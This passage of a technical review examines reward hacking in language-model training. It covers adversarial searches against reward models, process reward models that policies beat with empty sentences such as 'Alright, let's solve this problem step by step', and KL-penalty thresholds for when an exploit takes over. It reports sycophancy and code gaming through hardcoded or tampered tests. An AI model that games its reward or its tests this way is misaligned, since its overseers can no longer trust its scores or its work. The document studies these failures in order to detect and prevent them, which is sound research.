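All 800 responses from the shuffled attack on the Llama-based model outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attacker produced a jumble of repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule", which scored 43.8, compared with 30.6 for GPT-5's story.

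The reward model generally gives gibberish low scores. Random tokens scored far below real answers. Before training, the shuffled text averaged −18.2, and about 1% of it scored higher than GPT-5. Training raised the average by 62 points with the same shuffle. The exploit is a specific pattern that random sampling would almost certainly never produce.

Zhang and colleagues also truncated responses from the first version of the attack and scored what remained. The average score stayed below that of GPT-5's answers at lengths up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about +7 to above +30 over the last 256 tokens. They conclude that the effect depends on length. But truncation also removes the ending, and the reward model computes its score at the last token, so the ending could be the cause instead. Attaching the same ending to a shorter text would help separate the two explanations.

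Training used no KL penalty, which would have left an ordinary policy little incentive to write such text. Suppose the gibberish adds one nat of divergence per token, which is a low estimate. Over 2,048 tokens that comes to about 2,000 nats, and a lead of 26 points outweighs the resulting penalty only if $\beta$ is below about 0.013. Even without a penalty, the policy would have to write something similar by chance before training could reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that how often a policy already produces a pattern strongly affects whether it learns to exploit it. TOMPA therefore proves that a leading reward model makes very large errors, but ordinary training would be unlikely to reach them.

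### A Hacker and an Auditor

In Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, the attacker has an opponent that learns to recognize its exploits. The attacking policy, called the Hacker, looks for high-scoring responses to a reward model that stays fixed. The Auditor is a small neural network that reads the reward model's internal state and estimates the probability $A$ that a response earned its score honestly. The Hacker tries to maximize

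$$R(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y) - \beta_H\, \mathrm{KL}(H \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $H$ is the Hacker. With the paper's value of 0.5 for $\lambda_A$, the Hacker loses only 0.05 points when the Auditor is 90% sure that a response is genuine, but 2.3 points when the Auditor puts the probability at 1%. The KL term keeps the Hacker's text plausible, so it can't win with gibberish.

An excellent honest answer would also satisfy this reward. Beigi and colleagues report that 71% of the Hacker's finds were verified exploits. An alternative reward that multiplied the score by the Auditor's estimate lowered this to 44%, because it drew the Hacker towards ordinary good answers.

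The Auditor learns from examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are responses that people preferred in the original data and that also pass a check specific to the task. For the exploits, Beigi and colleagues choose among the Hacker's responses with the formula

$$S = (1 - C)\, G$$

$G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected scores. $C$ measures how closely the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's matches the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one, within the reward model's internal representation. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 7, then $G = (7 - 3)/(3 - 1) = 2$. With $C = 0.9$, the directions nearly match and $S$ is only 0.2, so the response is probably just better. If $C$ is 0.2 instead, $S$ rises to 1.6 and the response is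 a likely exploit.

The trained Auditor distinguished genuine responses from exploits that the reward model scored about as highly. On 500 of each, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits. The Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21, and those of GPT-4, which saw only the text, were 0.78 and 0.34. The reward model's internal state evidently contains information about exploits that is lost when the last layer reduces it to one number.

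Beigi and colleagues then train an ordinary policy on the reward $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is 2 or 3 depending on the task. At $\gamma = 2$, a response with $A = 0.89$ keeps 79% of its score and one with $A = 0.21$ keeps about 4%. (The multiplication makes sense only for positive scores, since shrinking a negative score towards zero would raise it.)

They tested the method on sycophancy and code gaming. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests by hardcoding their results or tampering with them. A third test, on overlong summaries, gave a similar pattern. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. All values are percentages except helpfulness, which is a score.

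| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Solutions passing hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after instruction tuning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| With a KL penalty for drifting | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| With the average of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| With a reward model repaired by Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
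| With a reward model retrained on the Hacker's finds | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| With the Auditor adjusting scores | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The Auditor removed almost all of the added sycophancy and about 70% of the added code gaming, with little or no loss of usefulness. Two other language models gave similar results.

Exploits also spread between tasks. In a separate experiment, training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. A search on one kind of prompt can therefore find weaknesses on another, although the Auditor's ability to detect exploits transferred poorly between code and other tasks.

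### Whether a shared bias can stay hidden

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to the fact that it tends to miss responses that both reward models overrate. They argue that the two models share the biases of their training data, so comparing their scores can't reveal those biases. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Comparing reward models' scores cannot reveal an error that all the models share equally. Suppose two models both give a flattering response 8 points. The response may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and both models may be wrong by 3. The scores are identical in the two cases, so no calculation based on them alone can tell the cases apart. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for any number of judges.

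They also show what happens when errors are partly shared. Let each of $J$ judges make a shared error $c$ plus an independent error $u$ of its own. Then the variance of the judges' average error and their expected disagreement $D$ are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Disagreement among judges shows only the errors they don't share. Averaging over more judges reduces the effect of those errors but not of the shared error. In Afrin and Shihab's experiment with real evaluators, four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they had to use another evaluator as the standard of quality, and noise in the standard can't be distinguished from an error that all the judges share.

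Adv-RM can miss a bias even if the second reward model has only a weak form of it. Suppose a flattering answer deserves a score of −1, but the target adds 3 points for flattery and the second model adds 1. With $\lambda = 10$, the attacker's reward for flattery is 2. That is more than the −9 for a good answer in the earlier table, but far less than the 31 for an exploit that only the target overrates. The attacker will therefore tend to drop flattery in favor of stranger text, which could help explain why the exploits Adv-RM finds include gibberish and missing punctuation.

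Reward models in a group often make the same errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained policies on groups of five reward models that differed in the random seed for their pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Averaging the scores improved results, but the policies still learned habits that all five models overrated. About 50% of answers were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

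Two later papers offer similar evidence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on one dataset and traced their shared biases to imbalances in that data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluators at once improved at school mathematics for a while, but then its accuracy fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising.

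However, reward models also make many errors that other reward models don't share. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found substantial disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed were more likely to overrate each other's top choice, so a second reward model is more informative if it was pretrained differently. In Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic setting, the two reward models differed only in the random seed that set the order of the training data, yet the attacker still found exploits on nearly every prompt.

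The results in the table above give a rough estimate of how much shared bias hurt Adv-RM. The method with the Auditor beat Adv-RM by 11.2 points on sycophancy, but it differs from Adv-RM in two ways. Its attacker, the Hacker, finds different exploits, and the Auditor adjusts scores throughout the policy's training. The row for a reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits isolates the first difference. Retraining on those exploits instead of Adv-RM's lowered sycophancy by 4.5 points, and the Auditor's adjustments account for the other 6.7. For code gaming, the different exploits account for 4.1 of the 18.0 points.

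Less than half of the advantage therefore comes from what the search found, and shared bias is only one possible reason for that part. The two sets of finds may also differ in number, variety or how natural they look. Adv-RM also reduced sycophancy. The policy trained on its repaired reward model was sycophantic 47.6% of the time, less often than policies trained with the KL penalty alone or with an average of several reward models. The argument about shared bias is sound, but these results don't show that shared bias explains most of the gap.

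The Auditor has a similar problem. It learns what a genuine response looks like from answers that people preferred, so if people preferred flattery, it may learn to accept it. Beigi and colleagues say that failures caused by the preference data itself may need other remedies. They reduce the risk by checking the genuine examples against task-specific measures, such as whether code passes its tests. According to Afrin and Shihab's proof, no amount of disagreement among a group of reward models can replace an outside signal of this kind without further assumptions.

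### What the search costs

Training an attacker takes about as much computing as training an ordinary policy. Bukharin and colleagues needed 32 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors (GPUs) to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 192 hours to train a policy on it, or 224 in total. Each attacker took another 192 hours. Two rounds of attack and retraining brought the total to 672 hours, three times the usual amount. Beigi and colleagues used eight A40 GPUs, which are less powerful, for about 72 hours each, or about 576 hours in total.

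Running a fixed suite takes far less compute. Applying all 28 of reWordBench's transformations to every pair in RewardBench would give about 167,000 texts, and the reward model would score each one only once. For a reward model with 8 billion parameters, this would probably take a few hours on a single A100.

An attacker is also harder to reuse than a fixed suite. Once trained, it can produce more exploits for the same reward model with little extra compute, but a retrained reward model needs a new attack. Since Adv-RM's exploits rarely worked on other reward models, a developer comparing several candidates would have to run a separate search on each.

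## A study that ran fixed tests, gradient search and policy training side by side

Fixed suites and searches are hard to compare when different teams run them on different reward models. *Reward Under Attack*, a 2026 conference paper by Tiwari and colleagues, avoids some of this difficulty. It tests a small set of overlapping reward models with a fixed suite, the token search mentioned earlier, and ordinary policy training. The three methods gave conflicting results. One reward model's scores barely changed with style, and it resisted the token search, yet a policy trained on its scores learned in fewer than 100 steps to get a perfect score with a single empty sentence.

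That model was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (Qwen-7B for short). The others were two sizes of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (Skywork-1.5B and Skywork-7B).

### Scoring a solution step by step

All three are process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Training one requires a label for every step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe how they built Qwen-7B and compare two automatic ways to get these labels. The first asks a large language model whether the step is correct. The second has a language model finish the solution from that step eight times and, in its simplest version, counts the step as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. They found it best to keep only the solutions for which both methods located the first error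 at the same step, about 40% of them in one test.

They also distinguish whether a step is correct from how likely the solution is to succeed from there, since a step's score could mean either. An opening such as "Let n be the number of apples" contains no mistake, so a model of correctness should score it near 1 on any problem about apples, but a model of eventual success should score it low if the solver nearly always gets the problem wrong.

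The step scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ then have to become one number. Two common rules are the mean and the minimum:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i$$

Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum step score for Qwen-7B. The choice of scoring rule affects which exploits are possible. If five steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the mean is 0.76 and the minimum is 0.2. Adding five empty "verification" steps that score 0.95 each raises the mean to 0.86 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. Deleting everything after the first step raises the minimum to 0.9.

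Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove the general version. If a solution has $k$ steps with mean score $\bar r$, appending $m$ steps with mean score $\bar u$ changes the overall mean by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u - \bar r)$$

but can never raise the minimum. Removing or rewriting the worst step can. They tested this on Qwen-7B by taking correct solutions to school mathematics problems, making the final answer wrong, and searching for additions that pushed the score above that of the correct original. In a sample of 120 solutions they found 44 such exploits under the mean, with a largest gain of 0.29, and only one under the minimum. On harder problems the minimum let through 19, but none gained more than 0.02.

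### Eight edits to stored solutions

The fixed suite, PRM-BiasBench, is built from *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 step-by-step solutions in which human experts marked the first error, if there was one. A language model edits these solutions or their questions in eight ways. The score should stay the same for the four edits that keep the mathematics intact, and should normally fall for the four that damage the reasoning or its connection to the question. The table gives the average change, on a scale from 0 to 1.

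| Edit | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pair the solution with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

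The results in the first four rows are about as good as a developer could hope for. Tiwari and colleagues summarize them as changes of less than 0.1, and the average changes are well below that. Individual solutions varied more, with standard deviations of up to 0.08. An earlier 2025 workshop version of *Reward Under Attack* reported only the fixed tests and concluded that PRMs are generally robust to superficial edits, unlike ordinary reward models, which are known to favor length.

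The checking procedure may make these results look slightly better than they are. GPT-4o checked every edit, but people reviewed only those that moved the score by more than 0.5. The reviewers could therefore discard a faulty paraphrase that caused a large change, while one that altered the meaning without affecting the score would stay in and count as a pass.

The last four rows are harder to interpret, because the paper's text and its summary table don't agree. According to the text, Qwen-7B misses mismatches between question and solution and Skywork shows the opposite pattern. In the table, Qwen-7B reacts more strongly than Skywork-7B to a swapped question and also to changed numbers, which are another kind of mismatch. It reacts less only when the question is missing altogether. (What a PRM ought to do without a question is debatable anyway.)

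The text may be describing individual cases instead of averages. For swapped questions, Qwen-7B's standard deviation was 0.35, larger than the average drop, so many solutions could have lost little while others lost almost everything. If every row uses the same solutions, they must have averaged at least 0.85 before editing, because changing the numbers lowered their average score by that amount. They would then still have averaged more than 0.5 when paired with the wrong question. This would justify saying that Qwen-7B often misses a swapped question, but not that Skywork-7B does better.

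A second conflict is harder to explain. According to a figure caption, Qwen-7B misses unfounded assumptions, but the table shows an average drop of 0.78.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. The table supports this much better for Skywork-7B than for Qwen-7B. Qwen-7B's scores collapse when only the numbers in the question change, which would barely affect the scores of a model that detected only fluency.

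### Adding tokens to flawed solutions

For the search, Tiwari and colleagues used flawed solutions to problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. They ran 1,000 rounds of optimization to find one string of tokens that would raise the scores of eight solutions to 2024 problems, then added the same string to eight solutions to 2025 problems. The table shows average scores with no added tokens and with 100.

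| Reward model | 2024 problems, none → 100 | 2025 problems, none → 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.24 → 0.95 | 0.31 → 0.92 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.38 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.66 → 0.44 | 0.29 → 0.25 |

Skywork-1.5B has a serious flaw: adding one string makes it score almost any of these bad solutions as excellent. The small or negative changes for the other two models are not good evidence that they are robust. On the 2024 problems, Skywork-7B's score was no higher with 100 optimized tokens than with 50. A longer string gives the search more options, so the search probably stopped well short of the best available string.

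With Qwen-7B, the problem was the kind of edit. A PRM processes text from left to right, so text added at the end can't change the scores of earlier steps or raise their minimum. Tiwari and colleagues therefore inserted the tokens between the question and the solution, where they could influence every later step. But inserting even one token cut the average from 0.66 to 0.36, and optimization never recovered more than part of this loss. Tiwari and colleagues explain that raising one step's score tended to lower another's. The search could add text but not delete it, so it couldn't remove the worst step.

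The study also measured how stable each result was by estimating the volume under the reward surface around the optimized tokens. A larger volume means that the reward stays high when the tokens change a little. Qwen-7B had the largest volume of the three models, 1.57 compared with 0.42 around random tokens, even though its optimized tokens lowered the reward. A large volume is therefore evidence of an exploit only if the optimized tokens also raise the reward above its starting point.

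### Training a policy on the scores

In the last experiment nobody was trying to attack anything. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 AIME problems, using Skywork-1.5B as the reward in one setting and Qwen-7B in the other. The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same problem and compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

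$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Responses with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. Because GRPO compares attempts with each other, it reinforces the highest-scoring attempt even on a problem that every attempt got wrong.

With Skywork-1.5B, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%, or about one of the year's 30 problems. With Qwen-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and answered each one with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

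The sentence contains no error, which is enough for a high score under the minimum rule. If each step of a real attempt at a hard problem has an 80% chance of being sound, a ten-step solution is free of errors only about 11% of the time, and a single bad step gives it a low score. A response that makes no mathematical claim avoids this risk. The policy found the deletion that the token search couldn't make, and extended it to the whole solution.

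The Skywork policy kept writing long solutions, so it was less obvious what it had learned. To find out, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to the 2025 problems rephrased and scored them again. Any gain in score that came from favored phrases rather than better reasoning should disappear when the wording changes.

| Text | Average score from Skywork-1.5B |
|---|---|
| Solutions by the policy before training | 0.246 |
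| Solutions by the policy after training | 0.641 |
| The same trained solutions, rephrased | 0.472 |

The share of the gain that vanished is

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the other 57% to content. Content here includes anything that survives a paraphrase, such as extra steps and confidently stated wrong results. Little of the gain can have come from correct mathematics, because the policy still solved almost none of the training problems.

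The calculation also lacks a control, because the untrained policy's solutions were not rephrased. If rephrasing had lowered their scores by 0.02, the average drop for Skywork-7B on stored solutions, the style share would fall only slightly, to about 38%. A larger uncertainty is whether the rephrasing always preserved the meaning of long and faulty solutions.

### Stored text and on-policy text

Rephrasing cost 0.02 points on stored solutions and 0.17 points on the trained policy's solutions. The edit was the same in both cases, and so was the expected result, that the score shouldn't change. The main difference is who wrote the text, and a simple model shows why this matters. Split a score into a part $c$ that depends on content and a part $s$ that depends on wording:

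$$r(x,y) = c(x,y) + s(x,y)$$

Nobody chose the wording in a stored dataset to raise this reward model's score. Some phrasings earn a small bonus and others a small penalty, $s$ averages about zero both before and after rewording, and the reward model passes the test. Training then makes phrasings with a high $s$ more common. Rewording replaces them with ordinary ones, for which $s$ is near zero on average, so the score falls by roughly the amount that the policy had gained from its wording.

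A metamorphic relation can therefore hold on stored text and fail on on-policy text without any change to the reward model. The stored test's average doesn't show this, but its spread hints at it. The effect of rephrasing on Skywork-7B had a standard deviation of 0.05, and the trained policy's loss was more than three times as large. Wording that scores so far above its paraphrases is rare in a dataset, but a policy only has to find it once to keep using it.

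These two results are probably less comparable than they appear. The stored-text result is for Skywork-7B and the on-policy result is for Skywork-1.5B, so the smaller model may have been more sensitive to wording from the start. The problems were also different. Running PRM-BiasBench on Skywork-1.5B would help considerably to show whether the smaller model was already more sensitive.

Testers can still reuse the relation by applying it to fresh responses from the policy at intervals during training. This would have raised an alarm for the Skywork policy, but probably not for the Qwen policy, because paraphrasing an empty opening sentence produces another one that should score just as well.

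None of PRM-BiasBench's eight edits removes steps from a solution, so the suite had no test for that exploit. A test that cuts a correct solution off after its first sentence and requires the score to fall would very likely have exposed Qwen-7B's flaw before any training. That test is easy to write once the exploit is known. *EST-PRM* (2026), a later fixed suite, tests other relations and finds Qwen-7B most sensitive to added steps and a Skywork PRM most sensitive to the position of steps, but neither weakness would have pointed to the empty-answer exploit.

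### How far the results generalize

Only Qwen-7B went through all three kinds of test. Skywork-7B went through the fixed suite and the token search, while Skywork-1.5B went through the token search and the training run. The study therefore didn't test whether an ordinary policy could exploit Skywork-7B, which resisted the search. The search results are based on only eight solutions per year. Qwen-7B's starting score was 0.66 for one set of eight and 0.29 for the other, which suggests that much depends on which solutions were sampled.

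The AIME problems were also so hard that the policy's accuracy would probably have stayed near zero with any reward model, even a perfect one. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics solved only 4% of the 2024 and 2025 problems in a single attempt. Tiwari and colleagues' policy was much smaller and had no such specialization. If it solved 1% of problems per attempt, a group of eight attempts would contain no correct solution 92% of the time, and GRPO would have almost nothing correct to reinforce.

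This weakens the headline contrast between near-perfect reward and near-zero accuracy, because a more capable policy might have learned some mathematics instead of finding the same exploit. Giving an empty sentence a perfect score is still an error in the reward model.

An earlier study, *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a stronger policy would first improve and then exploit the reward. It trained stronger policies on about 8,000 easier problems, using its own PRM and a reward close to the minimum of the step scores. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy's average accuracy across five benchmarks first rose from 39.5% to 49.3%. Then, at step 270, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policies eventually wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed.

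Cheng and colleagues attribute this exploit to the way a PRM scores each step from the text up to that point. The score for a harmless first line therefore can't reflect that nothing follows it. Their PRM had the highest average score on ProcessBench at the time, so the ability to find errors in stored solutions is little evidence that a PRM resists this exploit.

The reward rule also affected what the policy learned. When the step scores were summed instead, training collapsed by step 25 because the policy learned to write high-scoring planning steps and never solve the problem. With a different baseline for comparing responses, the policy put everything into one very long step. Checking the final answer on about a tenth of the problems prevented the empty responses in the main experiment and raised the average to 53.3%.

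Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) also compare mild selection with training in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They built two PRMs with the same architecture from the same solutions, one using human labels for each step and the other using a language model's own estimates of where the first error was. When each PRM chose the best of eight answers, average accuracy across three benchmarks was almost identical, at 60.0% and 60.1%.

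When the two PRMs were used as training rewards, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy began exploiting the one with human labels in fewer than 50 steps, but finished training on the other with no sign of exploiting it. A general-purpose policy of the same size did eventually exploit the second PRM. Gadetsky and colleagues have not yet fully explained why the second PRM was harder to exploit.

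## Which weaknesses trained policies actually exploit

Ordinary training found an exploit in Qwen-7B that both the fixed suite and the token search had missed. Some searches also return exploits that ordinary training seems very unlikely to find. Whether training finds an exploit depends largely on how far the exploit outscores other responses, how often the starting model already writes it, and how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model. The exact solution for the KL-penalized policy shows how these three factors combine.

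### When an exploit takes over a policy

Suppose the reference model writes an exploit with probability $p$. The exploit scores $\Delta$ points more than any other response, and all the other responses score the same. The exact solution multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so its share $q$ of the optimal policy's output satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

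The exploit makes up half of the output when both sides equal 1. Solving for $\Delta$ gives an adoption threshold:

$$\Delta_{1/2} = \beta \log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The table shows the threshold at $\beta = 0.1$ and how often the exploit would appear in a training run with eight responses to each of 100,000 prompts, if the policy kept behaving like the reference model.

| Probability under the reference model | Extra reward needed to take half the output | Expected appearances in 800,000 responses |
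|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.46 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.92 | 80 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.84 | 0.008 |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.76 | 0.0000008 |

An exploit with a probability of 1 in a trillion needs only three times as much extra reward to offset the KL penalty as one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, even though it is 100 million times rarer. The penalty is therefore weak protection against a rare exploit that scores very highly.

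Exploits also take over abruptly as $\beta$ falls. The exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and an advantage of 0.92 points makes up half of the output at $\beta = 0.1$. Doubling $\beta$ cuts its share to 1%, and lowering $\beta$ by a third raises it to 99%. A developer who slightly relaxes the penalty between two runs could therefore go from a healthy policy to a ruined one.

Real responses don't all score the same. The advantage then has to be measured from a baseline that gives the most weight to the best-scoring honest responses:

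$$b = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big|\, y \text{ is not the exploit}\big]$$

In the invented example from the first section, where the empty claim of expert approval scores 12 and an excellent answer scores 10, the claim makes up half of the policy's output at $\beta \approx 0.29$. If the starting model could write only adequate answers, worth 5, the claim would reach half at $\beta \approx 0.76$. With the same reward model, keeping the claim below half therefore takes a penalty more than twice as strong for the weaker policy, because none of its legitimate answers score highly. This may partly explain why exploits became dominant so quickly when Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy on competition problems it could hardly ever solve.

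### Likely, reachable and merely possible exploits

The threshold describes the best possible policy under the penalty, and Wahi stresses that training may never find that policy. A language model normally gives some probability to every sequence of tokens, so almost no exploit is impossible, but many are too rare to appear in any practical number of samples. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy writes. Wen and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their reinforcement-learning runs, which removes the threshold and leaves sampling as the main obstacle to finding an exploit.

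A policy can still reach a very rare exploit through a series of changes. Suppose the exploit requires four changes, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 once the earlier ones are in place, so the whole exploit has a probability of one in a trillion. At $\beta = 0.1$, each change needs about 0.69 points of reward to appear in half of the outputs, and four times 0.69 is the same 2.76 points as before. Splitting the exploit into steps therefore doesn't lower the total reward it needs, but a training run would sample each step hundreds of times, provided that each step raises the score by itself. If the first three changes lower the score and only the fourth makes up for them, the optimal policy is the same, but training will probably never reach it.

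These two conditions, enough reward and enough samples, sort exploits into three classes:

- An exploit is likely if the starting model already writes it often enough for training to sample it many times, and its advantage exceeds the threshold.
- It is reachable if the starting model almost never writes it, but a series of rewarded changes leads to it.
- It is merely possible if the reward model overrates it but training has no realistic chance of sampling it, or if its advantage is below the threshold.

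The biases that Wang and colleagues found in a leading reward model differ in how likely a trained policy is to exploit them. Triple spaces added 0.41 points. At $\beta = 0.1$, they would appear in half of responses only if the starting model already used them in about 1.6%, and none of the sampled responses had any. Specific false details added 2.5 points, enough to reach half of responses from a starting rate of about 1 in 72 billion. Language models invent details far more often than that, so this bias is a likely exploit. A policy could probably also reach the empty sentence that beat Qwen-7B, because cutting off the end of a solution can never lower its minimum step score, so the policy could shorten its answers gradually without losing reward. TOMPA's gibberish is merely possible for an ordinary chatbot.

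A tester can estimate $p$ for a discovered exploit without waiting for it to appear, because a language model assigns an exact probability to any text. The probability of one text is only a lower bound for that kind of exploit, since a policy could word it in many ways. For example, a particular 20-word claim of expert approval may have a probability of $10^{-20}$ even if one response in 10,000 makes some claim of this kind. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores. If a developer multiplies every score by ten and keeps $\beta$ the same, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the scores.

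### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

A fixed benchmark doesn't measure $p$ or $\Delta$ for any exploit. It could still be useful if reward models with high scores generally produced better policies. In October 2024, Wen and colleagues stated the problem as one of predicting policy regret. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true quality of a policy's responses. Among the policies within a given KL divergence of the starting model, regret is the shortfall from the best one, as a share of the gap between the best and the worst:

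$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}$$

Nobody can find the best policy exactly, so the study compared a policy trained on the tested reward model with one trained in the same way on the gold reward model. The score is the first policy's gain in quality divided by the second's. If quality starts at 2 and rises to 5 with the tested reward model and to 6 with the gold one, the score is three quarters. A negative score means that training on the tested reward model made the policy worse.

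Accuracy predicted this measure better for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning, and the gap was widest in mathematics. On mathematics prompts, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results but only 0.15 with results from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The quality of the responses in the test mattered more than which model they came from. Wen and colleagues expected that responses from the policy's own starting model might make the best test, but these gave no consistent improvement. Comparisons between middling and poor responses best predicted best-of-n results, while comparisons between very good and middling ones best predicted PPO results. They attribute this to PPO pushing the policy further, so that the reward model spends more of the training scoring good responses. The reward models in this experiment differed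 only in how many randomly chosen training labels had been flipped. Random flips probably produce fewer systematic biases than real preference data, so the experiment may understate the problem.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of reward models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. In five of its six parts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 selection on seven tasks.

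They then trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models. The starting policy, a version of the open 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3, averaged 54.1 on the nine evaluation tasks. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched this policy. The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so values cannot be compared across the two columns.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | After best-of-16 | After PPO |
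|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from the same family, deliberately trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on a different model, Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two from the same family, trained on unlike prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

A very low benchmark score was a useful warning, but above about 50 the score no longer predicted PPO performance. The nine matched reward models differ by 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differ by only 1.2. The highest-scoring reward model produced almost no improvement because it came from a different model family. Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between benchmark score and PPO performance, which becomes −0.72 when the three deliberately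 bad models are excluded. The negative value mostly reflects which reward models Malik and colleagues chose to include, but it shows that a positive correlation produced by deliberately bad models means little.

Best-of-n also failed to predict the results of training. The reward models built on Llama gave the best results under best-of-16 but some of the worst under PPO. A mild search can therefore be as misleading about training as a fixed benchmark.

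The mismatched policies may have ended close to where they started because the reward model gave them little useful guidance, so these results don't show that they found exploits. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, explains that even an accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently writes. Malik and colleagues also report each policy's best checkpoint, so a policy that improved and later collapsed, a possible sign of exploitation, would look the same as one that never collapsed.

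Developers of large models have run into the same problem. The Qwen2.5 team compared four reward models on several benchmarks, and none led on all of them. One scored 92% on RewardBench but only 50.5% on Chinese-language preferences, about the same as guessing. After repeated training experiments, the team concluded that a higher benchmark score did not necessarily lead to a better policy, though it published no policy results to support this. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training the same policy on reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Larger reward models generally worked better, but a higher RewardBench score did not always mean a better policy, and vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than the score. The policy raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, while answer length stayed much more stable with the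 largest one.

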